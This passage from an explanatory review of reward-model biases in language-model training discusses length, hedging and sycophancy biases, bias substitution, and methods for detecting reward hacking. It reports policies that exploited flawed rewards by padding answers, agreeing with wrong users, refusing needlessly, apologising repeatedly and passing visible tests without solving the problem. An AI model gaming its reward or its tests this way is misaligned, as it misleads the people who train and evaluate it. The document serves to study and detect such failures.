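| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The DeBERTa model did no better than chance on solutions of ordinary length, so its 83.7% comes from the padding rather than an ability to recognise correct mathematics. The newer models err in the opposite direction, as padding a right solution made it 7.5 to 25 percentage points less likely to beat the wrong one. The developers of these models had curated the training data to stop them from rewarding length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. The bias that Singhal and colleagues described is now harder to summarise, because a current reward model can score longer answers higher in general and still penalise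 a padded mathematical solution enough to score it below a wrong one.

Many people would prefer the shorter of two right solutions, so a reward model that does the same may just reflect its raters' preferences. The test allows for this by comparing each right solution with the same wrong one, instead of comparing the right solutions with each other. Even if raters dislike padding, it shouldn't make a right answer lose to a wrong one.

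Fein and colleagues checked the original solutions for correctness but don't report checking the padded versions, so mistakes introduced in the rewriting could explain part of the drop. They also didn't ask people to judge the pairs. A rater who doesn't check the arithmetic might also choose the short wrong solution, in which case the reward model has learned its raters' mistake.

### Answers that admit doubt

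For the next test, the team put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of right and wrong answers to questions from four benchmarks. They argue that a good reward model should rank the direct right answer first, then the hedged right answer, the hedged wrong answer, and the direct wrong answer last.

All five reward models penalised hedging too much. On average, right answers outscored direct wrong answers 22.6 percentage points less often when they were hedged. On mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged right answer above the direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

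The effect barely depended on whether the reward model could tell right answers from wrong ones. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version of a right answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the plain answers correctly, and 98.6% of the time when it had not. A policy trained on such scores would learn to stop hedging, because a direct answer scores higher even when it is a guess.

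Raters may partly share this preference, since someone who can't check an answer may find a firm one more helpful. The researchers set the desired ranking themselves and didn't derive it from human judgements.

### Agreement, order and style

Fein and colleagues measured sycophancy using questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest. When they added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer, the models scored that answer highest in 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63% (DeBERTa) of cases. The rate was 58% even for the strong AllenAI model. A likely source of this bias is the raters' own preference for agreement, which Sharma and colleagues found in preference labels.

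The order of the options in a question also affected the scores. In one version of the test, the user listed several possible answers in a sentence, and the team moved the right one from first place to last. The newer models generally did better when the right answer came first, while DeBERTa did better when it came last. The size of the effect varied greatly, even for one model. Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy differed by 24.3 points between the two positions on mathematics questions but not at all on BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning tasks. This effect is hard to defend as a preference of the raters, because the order of the options has no bearing on which answer is right.

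The evidence on writing style is weaker. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers written by 24 language models and calculated each answer's probability under ten language models. They counted an answer as typical of one model if that model assigned it a higher probability than the other nine did, and then correlated this measure with the learned reward.

The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but all five reward models gave higher scores to answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. A preference for the style of the language model that each reward model started from doesn't fully explain this. Skywork-Qwen-8B started from Qwen3-8B, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.06 with that model's style, compared with 0.24 for Qwen2.5-7B's.

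Fein and colleagues regard these correlations as contamination of the reward, but they didn't control for answer quality. Skywork-Llama-8B gave lower scores to answers typical of the older Llama 2 models, and those answers may have been worse. A controlled test would compare the same content written in two styles.

### Removing a bias from the network

A standard language reward model turns the whole answer into a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and a final layer turns that into a score. Fein and colleagues tested whether they could remove a bias by deleting one direction from the hidden state. For length, they averaged the hidden states of padded solutions, subtracted the average for ordinary ones and scaled the difference to length 1. This gives a direction $p$. The corrected hidden state is

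$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, usually 1. If the final layer is linear, with weights $w$, the score changes by $-\alpha\,(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$. Suppose $p \cdot h$ is 5 for a padded answer and 2 for an ordinary one, and $w \cdot p$ is −0.4. This direction then contributes −2.0 to the first score and −0.8 to the second. With $\alpha = 1$, both contributions disappear, along with the 1.2-point disadvantage of the padded answer. The correction requires some labelled examples but no retraining.

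It worked well for length and hedging. In the newer models, the gap between ordinary and padded right solutions shrank from 7.5–25 points to 3–6.4 points, though the improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. DeBERTa fell to about 46% on both kinds of solution, which confirms that it had relied almost entirely on length. The average penalty for hedging a right answer fell from 22.6 points to about zero. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B now scored the direct version higher 65.4% of the time when it had ranked the plain answers correctly and 33.7% of the time when it had not, so its preference for firmness began to depend on whether the answer was right.

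Results for the order of options were mixed. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the spread in DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points, while Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed at about 7.7.

The same method failed on sycophancy. The table shows the results for two of the reward models. The last column covers questions that the reward model got wrong on its own, where following the user's suggestion would have corrected the error.

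| Reward model and questions | Correction | Follows a wrong suggestion | Follows a right suggestion after its own mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B, BigBench | Before | 36.5% | 57.0% |
| | After | 16.0% | 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, mathematics | Before | 75.6% | 96.3% |
| | After | 88.7% | 27.6% |

Removing the direction for agreement made Skywork-Qwen-8B less responsive to both good and bad suggestions. In the AllenAI model, it made both kinds of error more common.

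To help explain the difference, the team trained a simple linear classifier to tell apart two groups of hidden states. In the four newer models, it separated padded from ordinary solutions almost perfectly, and after the team removed one direction from the hidden states, a new classifier did much worse. But in most of the reward models, the classifier could barely distinguish agreement with a right suggestion from agreement with a wrong one. If the two kinds of agreement have similar hidden states, removing a single direction can't eliminate one and keep the other.

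Even a direction that represents a bias can contain useful information. In another experiment, the team added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked whether the reward models preferred higher confidence on the questions they got right. The full correction raised the correlation between preferring higher confidence and being right from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. A half-strength correction left the correlation for Skywork-Llama-8B unchanged.

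Applying several corrections at once lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. But the corrections also brought little practical benefit to the best reward models. When each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics questions, the length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of this gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%, while none of the others changed by more than 0.2 points. Among ordinary solutions to the same question, the newer models' scores had almost no correlation with length even before the correction. These models penalised padding heavily only when given heavily padded solutions, though a policy might begin to produce unusual answers during training.

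The same experiments show that a correction can reduce length bias across prompts without reducing it among answers to the same prompt. An earlier method, post-hoc reward calibration, estimates the effect of length across all prompts together. On open-ended instructions, it reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, the average size was 0.12, slightly more than the 0.10 without correction. A policy gains only from outscoring other answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within each prompt is the relevant measure.

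### How correcting length can make a policy overconfident

Fein and colleagues didn't train policies on the corrected rewards. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained policies on rewards corrected with a simpler method. The two teams overlap, so the papers aren't fully independent.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 600 steps on scores from Skywork-Llama-8B, subtracting a penalty for length:

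$$\tilde r = \hat r - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

The experiment compared $\lambda$ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four runs for each. When $\lambda$ is 4, a 300-token answer loses 12 points, so the policy gains 8 points by cutting it to 100 tokens.

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer questions correctly on TriviaQA, where it has to supply the answer itself. Its accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias leads the policy to exploit another.

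A small calculation shows how this can happen even if the reward for confidence stays the same. Suppose the length and confidence of the starting policy's answers are normally distributed, and longer answers tend to sound less confident, with a correlation of −0.5. Let the learned reward be length plus half of confidence, both measured in standard deviations. For a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy shifts the two averages by

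$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\Sigma\, g$$

where $g$ contains the reward's weights on the two features and $\Sigma$ their variances and covariance. With $\beta = 1$, average length rises by 0.75. Average confidence stays the same, because the reward for confidence exactly offsets the loss of confidence that comes with longer answers. If the developer now removes length from the reward, confidence rises by 0.5 and length falls to 0.25 below its starting level. The old length bias had been hiding the confidence bias.

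The shift towards confidence in the experiment has at least two possible explanations. Fein and colleagues found that Skywork-Llama-8B strongly favours direct answers, so training may have made the policy more direct once longer answers no longer raised the reward. But hedges also add words, so the length penalty might have removed them even if the reward model scored confident and hedged answers equally. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which could explain the fall in accuracy. The comparison with unpenalised training doesn't separate these explanations, and it covers only one policy model and one reward model.

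Developers usually test a correction on a fixed set of answers. The simplest way of removing length from the reward brings the measured effect of length on that set to exactly zero and leaves the measured effects of other features unchanged, so the correction is bound to look successful. But the trained policy writes different answers, and the features may have different effects in those.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or makes the policy worse. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every answer in the set. They reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases and found that none came with the evidence needed to tell these outcomes apart.

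They recommend optimising at least two different policies against the corrected reward, or selecting the best of many answers from each, and then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the results. This would reveal a shift in any of these features, but a shift towards something nobody thought to measure, such as frequent use of the word "galactic", could still go unnoticed.

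### A reward model that favoured apologies

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, report that their reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing an apology. During reinforcement learning, the policy learned to apologise repeatedly because this raised its reward, and it continued until training collapsed.

They don't identify the labels responsible. The error could plausibly come from comparisons in which labelers preferred a polite refusal to a harmful answer. If those refusals often begin with an apology, a reward model could learn to reward the apology itself, even in answers to harmless questions. The apology would then be a misleading cue, like the dashboard light in the braking example.

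Features of this kind help predict raters' choices. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten models on Anthropic's published comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. From the text alone, the models scored below 0.74 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score rose to 0.84 when the models also received explicit measures of length, refusal, toxicity and relevance to the prompt. Each feature had a weak effect by itself, and combinations mattered more. For instance, an apology may be a good sign after a dangerous request but a bad one after a request for a recipe, so a reward model has to learn the combination of apology and request.

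Huang and colleagues also looked for signs of reward hacking inside the policy. For each of 100 prompts, they sorted answers by hand into eight that exploited the reward model and eight normal ones, and fed them to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They averaged the hidden states over each answer and calculated the cosine similarity between these averages, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction.

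| Answers compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Both normal | 0.75 |
| Both exploiting the reward model | 0.67 |
| One of each | 0.45 |

The gap suggests that the hidden states could help detect such answers. But hidden states also represent the wording, and a person could sort the answers just by reading the text, so a simple text classifier might detect them equally well. The team didn't test whether the gap would identify a kind of exploit that nobody had yet sorted by hand.

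R2M, the proposed remedy, gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states and updates part of the reward model after each round of policy training. With one of the training algorithms tested, it raised the Llama policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers, from 30.2% to 38.2%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

It is less clear that R2M would have stopped the apologies. The method collects no new human labels. For each prompt, it labels the answer with the highest learned reward as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected, then trains the reward model on that pair. If an apology has the highest score, the update will train the reward model to keep scoring it above the alternative. The experiments produced better policies on average, but they didn't test a reward model that already scored apologies highly.

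### Plotting learned reward over the words of an answer

In a game, a learned reward curve shows the rewards that the agent actually receives. A language reward model normally scores an answer from the hidden state at its last token, but it produces a hidden state at every token. Applying the final layer to all of them gives a similar curve for the answer, which can be used to look for the word at which the reward model went wrong.

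If the reward model reads from left to right, its value at each token is the score it would give if the text stopped there. But it learned to score only finished answers, so its values in the middle are extrapolations. In Nikulkov's tests, the values halfway through an answer were little better than guessing.

Part of that weakness is unavoidable, because the second half of an answer can change which of two answers is better. It is also unclear what the correct value for a partial answer would be. The curve could measure the quality of the text so far or predict the final score, and standard training does not train the model to do either. If an answer starts with a wrong guess and later corrects it, a curve that measures the text so far should stay low until the correction, while one that predicts the final score could be high from the start if answers that begin this way usually recover.

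Treating the values as rewards for individual tokens also makes the total depend on the answer's length. If the curve stays at 2, its values add up to 200 for an answer of 100 tokens and 600 for one of 300 tokens, although both get a final score of 2. It is safer to use the change in value from one token to the next. These changes add up to the final score minus the value just before the answer began, so errors in the middle cancel, as they do in potential shaping.

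Other kinds of model give the curve a clearer meaning. If raters label each step of a solution, the model learns to score a solution at the end of each step, so a drop there is a real prediction that the step is bad. Values between the ends of steps are still extrapolations. With DPO, the implicit reward splits exactly into one term per token:

$$\hat r(x, y) = c \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

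Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. A large positive term means training made the policy much more likely to choose that token there. This can show where training changed the policy's choices, which isn't always where a reader would notice a fault. If training teaches a policy to open with "Certainly" and then agree with the user, most of the reward may fall on the harmless first word, because the starting policy would probably also have agreed after "Certainly".

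For a standard reward model, changing a word in the finished answer and scoring it again is often more informative. Oprea and Bâra used LIME, which makes many such changes and estimates how much each word contributes to the score. They found that the scores depended more on safety and supportive phrasing in context than on isolated keywords. The edited text can be unnatural, so this method also takes the reward model somewhat outside its training data. But each version is a whole answer, and researchers can directly test whether an apology, for example, raises the score. They can delete only the apology and compare the two scores.

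## Finding errors when the true reward is unknown

A reward model for open-ended writing usually comes with no game score or gold reward model to check it against. The table lists several methods that work without either, roughly in order of the effort they take.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | Labelled pairs that the model has not seen | One percentage | A poor overall fit | Rare faults; mistakes that the raters also make |
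| Reading high-scoring answers | A policy's answers and a reader's time | Suspicious patterns | Overrated answers that a reader can recognise | Faults that the policy does not yet produce |
| Controlled pairs | Answers and edited copies | The effect of one feature on the score | Any feature that someone tests | Every other feature |
| Several reward models | Two or more models, trained separately | The spread of their scores | Errors that differ between models | Errors that the models share |
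| Trained detectors | Examples of exploits | A suspicion score for each answer | Exploits like those in the examples | New kinds of exploit |

### Held-out accuracy and benchmarks

Held-out accuracy is easy to measure, because the developer only has to keep some labelled pairs out of training. It can show that a reward model has failed to learn its labels, but a rare fault barely changes it. In the earlier example where 2% of answers were bad but overrated, only 3.9% of random pairs contain exactly one such answer, so a reward model can get all of those pairs wrong and still score 96%.

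Noisy labels make the fault even harder to detect. Suppose the reward model agrees with raters on 75% of ordinary pairs but only 5% of pairs with one overrated answer. Its overall accuracy is then 72.3%, and nobody would know that it should have been 75%.

Public benchmarks use harder comparisons. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unused questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The prompts test factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter. Other prompts each have several equally good answers. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, the reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, without strongly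 favouring red over green.

Models that led the original RewardBench scored at least 20 points lower on the new version. The best of the leading models that Malik and colleagues list, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions.

Developers mainly want to know whether a better score on such a benchmark leads to a better policy. *RM-Bench* (2024) reported that, in best-of-n sampling from one 13-billion-parameter policy, reward models with higher scores on its benchmark picked better answers to coding and mathematics problems. Malik and colleagues also report a strong relationship between scores on their benchmark and best-of-n performance. For reinforcement learning, they call their benchmark a helpful signal but warn that a policy can turn out much worse if the reward model comes from a different line of base models. The top-ranked reward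 model may therefore be the wrong choice.

Several later results are less encouraging. *R-Align* (2026) studied generative reward models, which write out their reasons before giving a verdict. On three benchmarks, the correlation between a model's accuracy and the quality of the policies trained on it was only 0.22 to 0.38. On one of these benchmarks, every model scored between 73% and 76%, and a range that narrow tends to produce a weak correlation even if accuracy matters. But on the same benchmark, a score that also took the written reasons into account had a correlation of 0.95 with policy quality, so the models differed in something that accuracy didn't measure. This score can't be computed for a standard reward model, which outputs only a number.

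*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that reward models' scores on its benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with reinforcement learning results. The correlations for two other benchmarks were lower, from 0.03 to 0.14. All of these figures are rounded multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the comparison covered only six reward models. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so these results don't establish that any of the three benchmarks is useful, or that one is better than another.

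*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) tests this more directly by training the same 7-billion-parameter policy on reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. RewardBench scores tracked the quality of the reward models overall, but a reward model with a higher score didn't always produce a better policy. How easily the policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. With the smallest reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, but answer length stayed much more stable with the largest.

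Part of the problem is that accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that some errors don't harm a policy in training, and a few help it. For instance, it hardly matters which of two poor answers the reward model prefers if the policy soon stops writing either. The paper proposes versions of accuracy that give harmful errors more weight. These usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

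Low accuracy is a good reason to reject a reward model, but accuracy is a poor way to choose between two good models that differ by only a few points.

### Reading the answers that score highest

Reading answers at random is a slow way to find rare faults. If one answer in 1,000 has a serious fault, a reader has to read about 3,000 random answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Sorting answers by learned reward can greatly reduce the reading needed to find a rare fault. If the fault appears in one answer in 1,000, the reward model can automatically score 3,000 answers, of which three on average will be faulty. If those score above 99% of the ordinary answers, they will be among the top 30 or 40, which a person can read in an afternoon. Sorting doesn't help find faulty answers with ordinary scores, but training on the learned reward won't make those much more common either.

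Scores aren't comparable across prompts, so answers should be ranked separately for each prompt. A good design is to sample 100 answers to each of 30 prompts, then read only the highest-scoring answer to each and a mid-scoring one for comparison. For an agent in a game or simulator, the clips compared should be of equal length, because an arbitrary positive offset in the reward at each step gives longer clips a higher total.

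The number of exploits found depends on which policy wrote the answers. A starting policy may almost never produce an exploit that a trained one produces all the time. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to find exploits and examined answers with learned rewards above 0.85. The table shows how many of these answers were exploits.

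| Kind of exploit | Exploits | Genuinely good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a user who is wrong | 74 | 32 |
| Padding an answer | 109 | 10 |
| Passing a program's visible tests without solving the problem | 303 | 2 |

These proportions come from a policy that was looking for exploits, so they aren't typical of ordinary training. But they show that after heavy optimisation, someone who reads from the top of the list may find errors quickly.

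Reviewers still have to recognise the fault. Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved many wrong answers, and a reviewer who also had three minutes would probably do the same. Reviewers therefore need something the original raters lacked, such as more time, a reference answer or the means to run the code. They should also compare answers, because a single reply can't show that a model habitually starts with "Okay".

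### Changing one feature at a time

If most of the top answers contain lists, the reward model may favour lists, or those answers may simply be better. Comparing the rewards for an answer and an edited copy that differs only in the list can show whether the list itself raises the reward. Fein and colleagues used such controlled pairs to study padding and hedging.

Editing an answer to change one feature can change others. A language model asked to remove a list may also tidy the prose, which may change the score. In 2024, Reber and colleagues proposed rewriting the answer twice, first to change the feature and then to change it back, so that both versions being compared have been rewritten.

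The larger limitation is that someone has to think of the feature first. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, automated this step in September. Their procedure trains a language model, the explainer, to suggest features worth testing:

1. The reward model scores two answers to the same prompt.
2. The explainer suggests features that might account for the difference, such as "restates the question before answering".
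3. Another language model adds the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
4. The reward model scores both edited answers. A suggestion passes if adding the feature raised the score and removing it lowered the score.
5. The explainer trains on the results with DPO, with suggestions that passed as the preferred outputs and those that failed as the rejected ones.

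In one example, a user asks why cattle can fly. The lower-scoring answer rambles about the biology of cattle. Adding an opening sentence saying that cattle cannot fly raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. Removing the direct denial from the start of the higher-scoring answer lowered its score from 7.1 to 5.8. Here the reward model gives higher scores to answers that begin by correcting the user's false assumption, which most people would also want.

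In another example, the suggested feature was asking the user which type of wave they meant. Adding such a question raised the score from −4.2 to −1.7, but the edit also deleted an irrelevant question about water on the moon, so the deletion may have caused some of the increase.

He and colleagues tested the explainers on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, with three suggestions per pair. Between 38% and 48% of the suggestions passed both halves of the test, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without this training. An older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes had a pass rate of 19% to 23%. If edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of the suggestions would pass, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. A single pass is therefore weak evidence, and a feature deserves attention only if it passes on many pairs.

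The team looked for biases in the reward model RM-Mistral-7B using 50 pairs. For each pair, they kept a feature only if it passed both halves of the test and the reward model had disagreed with the human label. GPT-5.5 then grouped and filtered the remaining features, which left six suspected biases. The paper illustrates each bias with an edit to the same answer, "You can expect around 70% accuracy", which replies to a question about an updated model.

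| Suspected bias | Edit to the answer |
|---|---|
| Padding | Repeats the 70% estimate in other words |
| Polished style | Changes "expect" to "anticipate" and "around" to "approximately" |
| Repeating the user's context | Starts by restating the earlier accuracy of 68% |
| Broadening the scope | Adds a remark about precision and recall |
| Assertiveness | Changes "can expect" to "should expect" |
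| Precise uncertainty | Adds that confidence in the estimate is roughly 80–90% |

Most of these features would be hard to guess in advance, which is the main advantage of letting a program suggest them. But they come from only 50 pairs, and the paper doesn't report how much each one changes the score. The reward model can also disagree with a human label because the rater made a mistake, in which case the feature may be harmless.

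He and colleagues then repeated the search for each of three reward models and tried to train the biases out. They took human-labelled pairs and had GPT-4o insert a suspected bias into the rejected answer, leaving the preferred answer unchanged. A second check removed pairs in which the preferred answer was no longer clearly better. For RM-Mistral-7B this left 775 pairs, which they mixed with the same number of ordinary ones. They trained a control model on the same total number of pairs, all ordinary. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to misleading features, while JudgeBench tests general ability. Each cell gives the score before retraining, after retraining on ordinary pairs only, and after retraining with the targeted pairs.

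| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

The targeted pairs helped, but in the control, extra training on ordinary pairs produced more than half of each reward model's improvement on RewardHackBench. The targeted pairs made a clearer difference on JudgeBiasBench for the two weaker models, but the Skywork model, which was the strongest to begin with, hardly changed.

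The paper also splits the RewardHackBench scores into five broad categories, such as sycophancy and style, but it doesn't report separate results for the six biases, so readers can't tell which of them weakened, if any. The team also didn't train a policy on the repaired reward models. In Baldo and colleagues' counselling experiment, a policy trained on a repaired reward model learned to exploit different errors, and the same could happen here.

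### Comparing several reward models

Reward models trained separately on the same labels usually agree where the labels are informative, but may differ elsewhere. A developer can therefore look for errors where the models disagree most, without anyone first suggesting a feature to check. For example, if five reward models give a fast-spinning robot arm rewards of 6, −2, 1, 9 and 0, the labels evidently didn't determine how to score it. The developer can also train the policy on the average or the lowest of the five rewards, so that it gains less from behaviour that only one model overrates.

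This fails if all the models make the same mistake. If each of the five has learned to reward apologies, they might all add between 1.8 and 2.2 for one, and the small spread would look reassuring. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a part that all the models share, with standard deviation $\sigma_s$, and an independent part of its own, with standard deviation $\sigma_o$. The variance of the error in the average of $k$ models is then

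$$\sigma_s^2 + \frac{\sigma_o^2}{k}$$

If the error shared by all models and the error specific to each model both have a standard deviation of 1, a single model's total error has a standard deviation of 1.41, and the average of five models has 1.10. Averaging more models can't bring this below 1, because the shared error remains. The spread between models reflects only the model-specific part, $\sigma_o$, so it can't be used to detect the shared error.

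Reward models can share errors for at least two reasons. Models that start from the same pretrained network can inherit the same biases, as Christian and colleagues found for Llama and Gemma. Models trained on the same labels can also learn the same mistakes from them. Combining models with different bases can expose the first kind of error but not the second. Even models with different bases can share an error. The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested came from three families of language model, and all five penalised hedging too much.

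Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. Beigi and colleagues later trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy on one reward model and on the average of several, and their results fit this conclusion.

| Policy | Gives in to a wrong user | Games the tests in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
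| Trained on one reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Trained on the average of several | 49.8% | 40.6% |

Averaging removed about half of the increase in sycophancy and less than a third of the increase in test gaming. It also lowered the policy's helpfulness score from 79.2 to 66.9. Another method, which finds answers that reward models disagree on and retrains on them, left sycophancy at 47.6% and gaming at 36.4%. Beigi and colleagues argue that such methods miss these exploits because the reward models all learn the same biases from the same data. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by training the models on different data.

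### Training a detector

A detector estimates whether a high-scoring answer is an exploit. Training one requires examples of exploits. Adversarial Reward Auditing, which Beigi and colleagues proposed in February 2026, generates them automatically. One language model learns to write answers that a frozen reward model overrates, and a second network, the auditor, learns to distinguish those answers from ones that people preferred. The two train in alternation, so the auditor keeps training on exploits that it previously missed. The auditor takes the reward model's hidden state as input instead of the text, on the theory that the hidden state contains information about exploits that the final score leaves out.

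The team measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector scores a random exploit as more suspicious than a random genuine answer. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The auditor's AUC was 0.82 for sycophancy, 0.79 for padding and 0.84 for gaming tests.

In another test, the team picked 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with high learned rewards. The reward model gave the two groups almost the same average score, 0.91 and 0.89. The auditor estimated how likely each answer was to be genuine, averaging 0.89 for the genuine answers and 0.21 for the exploits. GPT-4, which saw only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34.

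The paper also reports error rates of only about 4% to 9% among high-reward answers, for both missed exploits and false alarms. A detector with those error rates would have an AUC of at least 0.85, so the error rates must come from an easier set of answers than the reported AUCs. In the test with 1,000 answers, the genuine ones came from the preference data and the exploits came from a model trained to produce them. The auditor may therefore have learned partly to recognise where an answer came from. The team didn't rule out this shortcut, though they did rule out another that would have resulted from how they chose the training examples.

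An auditor trained on one kind of exploit sometimes recognised another. When it was trained on sycophancy and tested on padding, or the reverse, its AUC was 0.75 to 0.77, almost as good as on the exploits it had trained on. When either the training or the test involved gaming code, the AUC fell to between 0.55 and 0.62, not much better than guessing. An auditor could therefore easily miss an exploit unlike its training examples.

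The auditor can also reduce the reward of suspicious answers while a policy trains. This lowered sycophancy to 36.4%, close to its level before reinforcement learning, while retraining the reward model on the same exploits lowered it only to 43.1%. The auditor needs access to the reward model's hidden states, so people who can only request scores cannot use it. Beigi and colleagues also note that it may miss failures caused by faults in the preference labels.

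A second method from the same month needs no access to the reward model at all. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from answers that a policy wrote before and after reinforcement learning. The method has three stages:

1. A network sees one answer from the trained policy and several from the starting policy, and learns to give the trained policy's answer the highest score. These scores serve as an estimate of the reward that the policy was trained on.
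2. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state down into a small number of active features, splits each score into contributions from separate features.
3. The researchers compare these contributions on known exploits with those on ordinary answers. A feature comes under suspicion if it adds to the score of the exploits and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal.

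In theory, the first stage recovers the same log ratio as the implicit reward in DPO, up to a constant for each prompt, but it needs only the two policies' answers, not their probabilities. In tests with five known reward models, the rank correlation between reconstructed and actual reward was 0.81 to 0.89. The method can't recover the reward for behaviour that neither policy produces, so it reveals only the reward model errors that one policy learned to exploit.

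The suspicious features were often easy to interpret. For a policy that wrote overlong answers, the team found 22 such features, which fell into four groups: elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. The total contribution of suspicious features detected exploits with an AUC of 0.88 for overlong answers and 0.86 for needless refusals, while the learned reward alone gave AUCs of 0.68 and 0.71. Answer length alone reached 0.79 on overlong answers, so a simple rule does fairly well when the developer already knows what to look for.

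The third stage of IR³ needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled exploits, so someone must find the problem before the method can explain it. The team acknowledges that this limits the method's use against unanticipated exploits.

General-purpose language models can also detect reward hacking without special training. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, October 2026) combined eleven public datasets into one benchmark for this task. It defines reward hacking broadly, as any behaviour that satisfies an evaluation without doing the intended task. The detector reads a prompt and everything the policy did in response, then estimates the probability of reward hacking. The main comparison used 5,021 such records from six of the datasets.

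| Detector | AUC | Accuracy | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 93.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 93.4% | 2.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 89.9% | 6.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 86.1% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 75.3% | 35.3% |

A sixth model, Grok 4.1 Fast, reached 0.960 but missed one dataset because its provider withdrew it before the tests were complete.

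The detectors did worse on the records that most resemble the work of autonomous agents. The four best models in the table were 11 to 16 points less accurate on two datasets of long sessions with software tools than on the rest, and they caught a much smaller share of the exploits. These two datasets also differ from the others in topic, length and labelling, so tool use may not be the cause.

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when exploits are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers are exploits. A detector that catches all 100 and wrongly flags 2.2% of the rest would flag about 2,300 answers, more than 95% of them harmless. Reviewers would still have far fewer answers to read than the full 100,000.

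Extra training doesn't reliably fix a weak detector. Quan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on five of six datasets and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each dataset. The average AUC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but on one dataset it dropped from 0.869 to 0.729. A version trained on multiple-choice questions scored 0.999 on new questions of that type and 0.492 on open-ended records, slightly worse than guessing. This result and the auditor's trouble with code suggest that a detector's score on familiar exploits poorly predicts its score on new ones.

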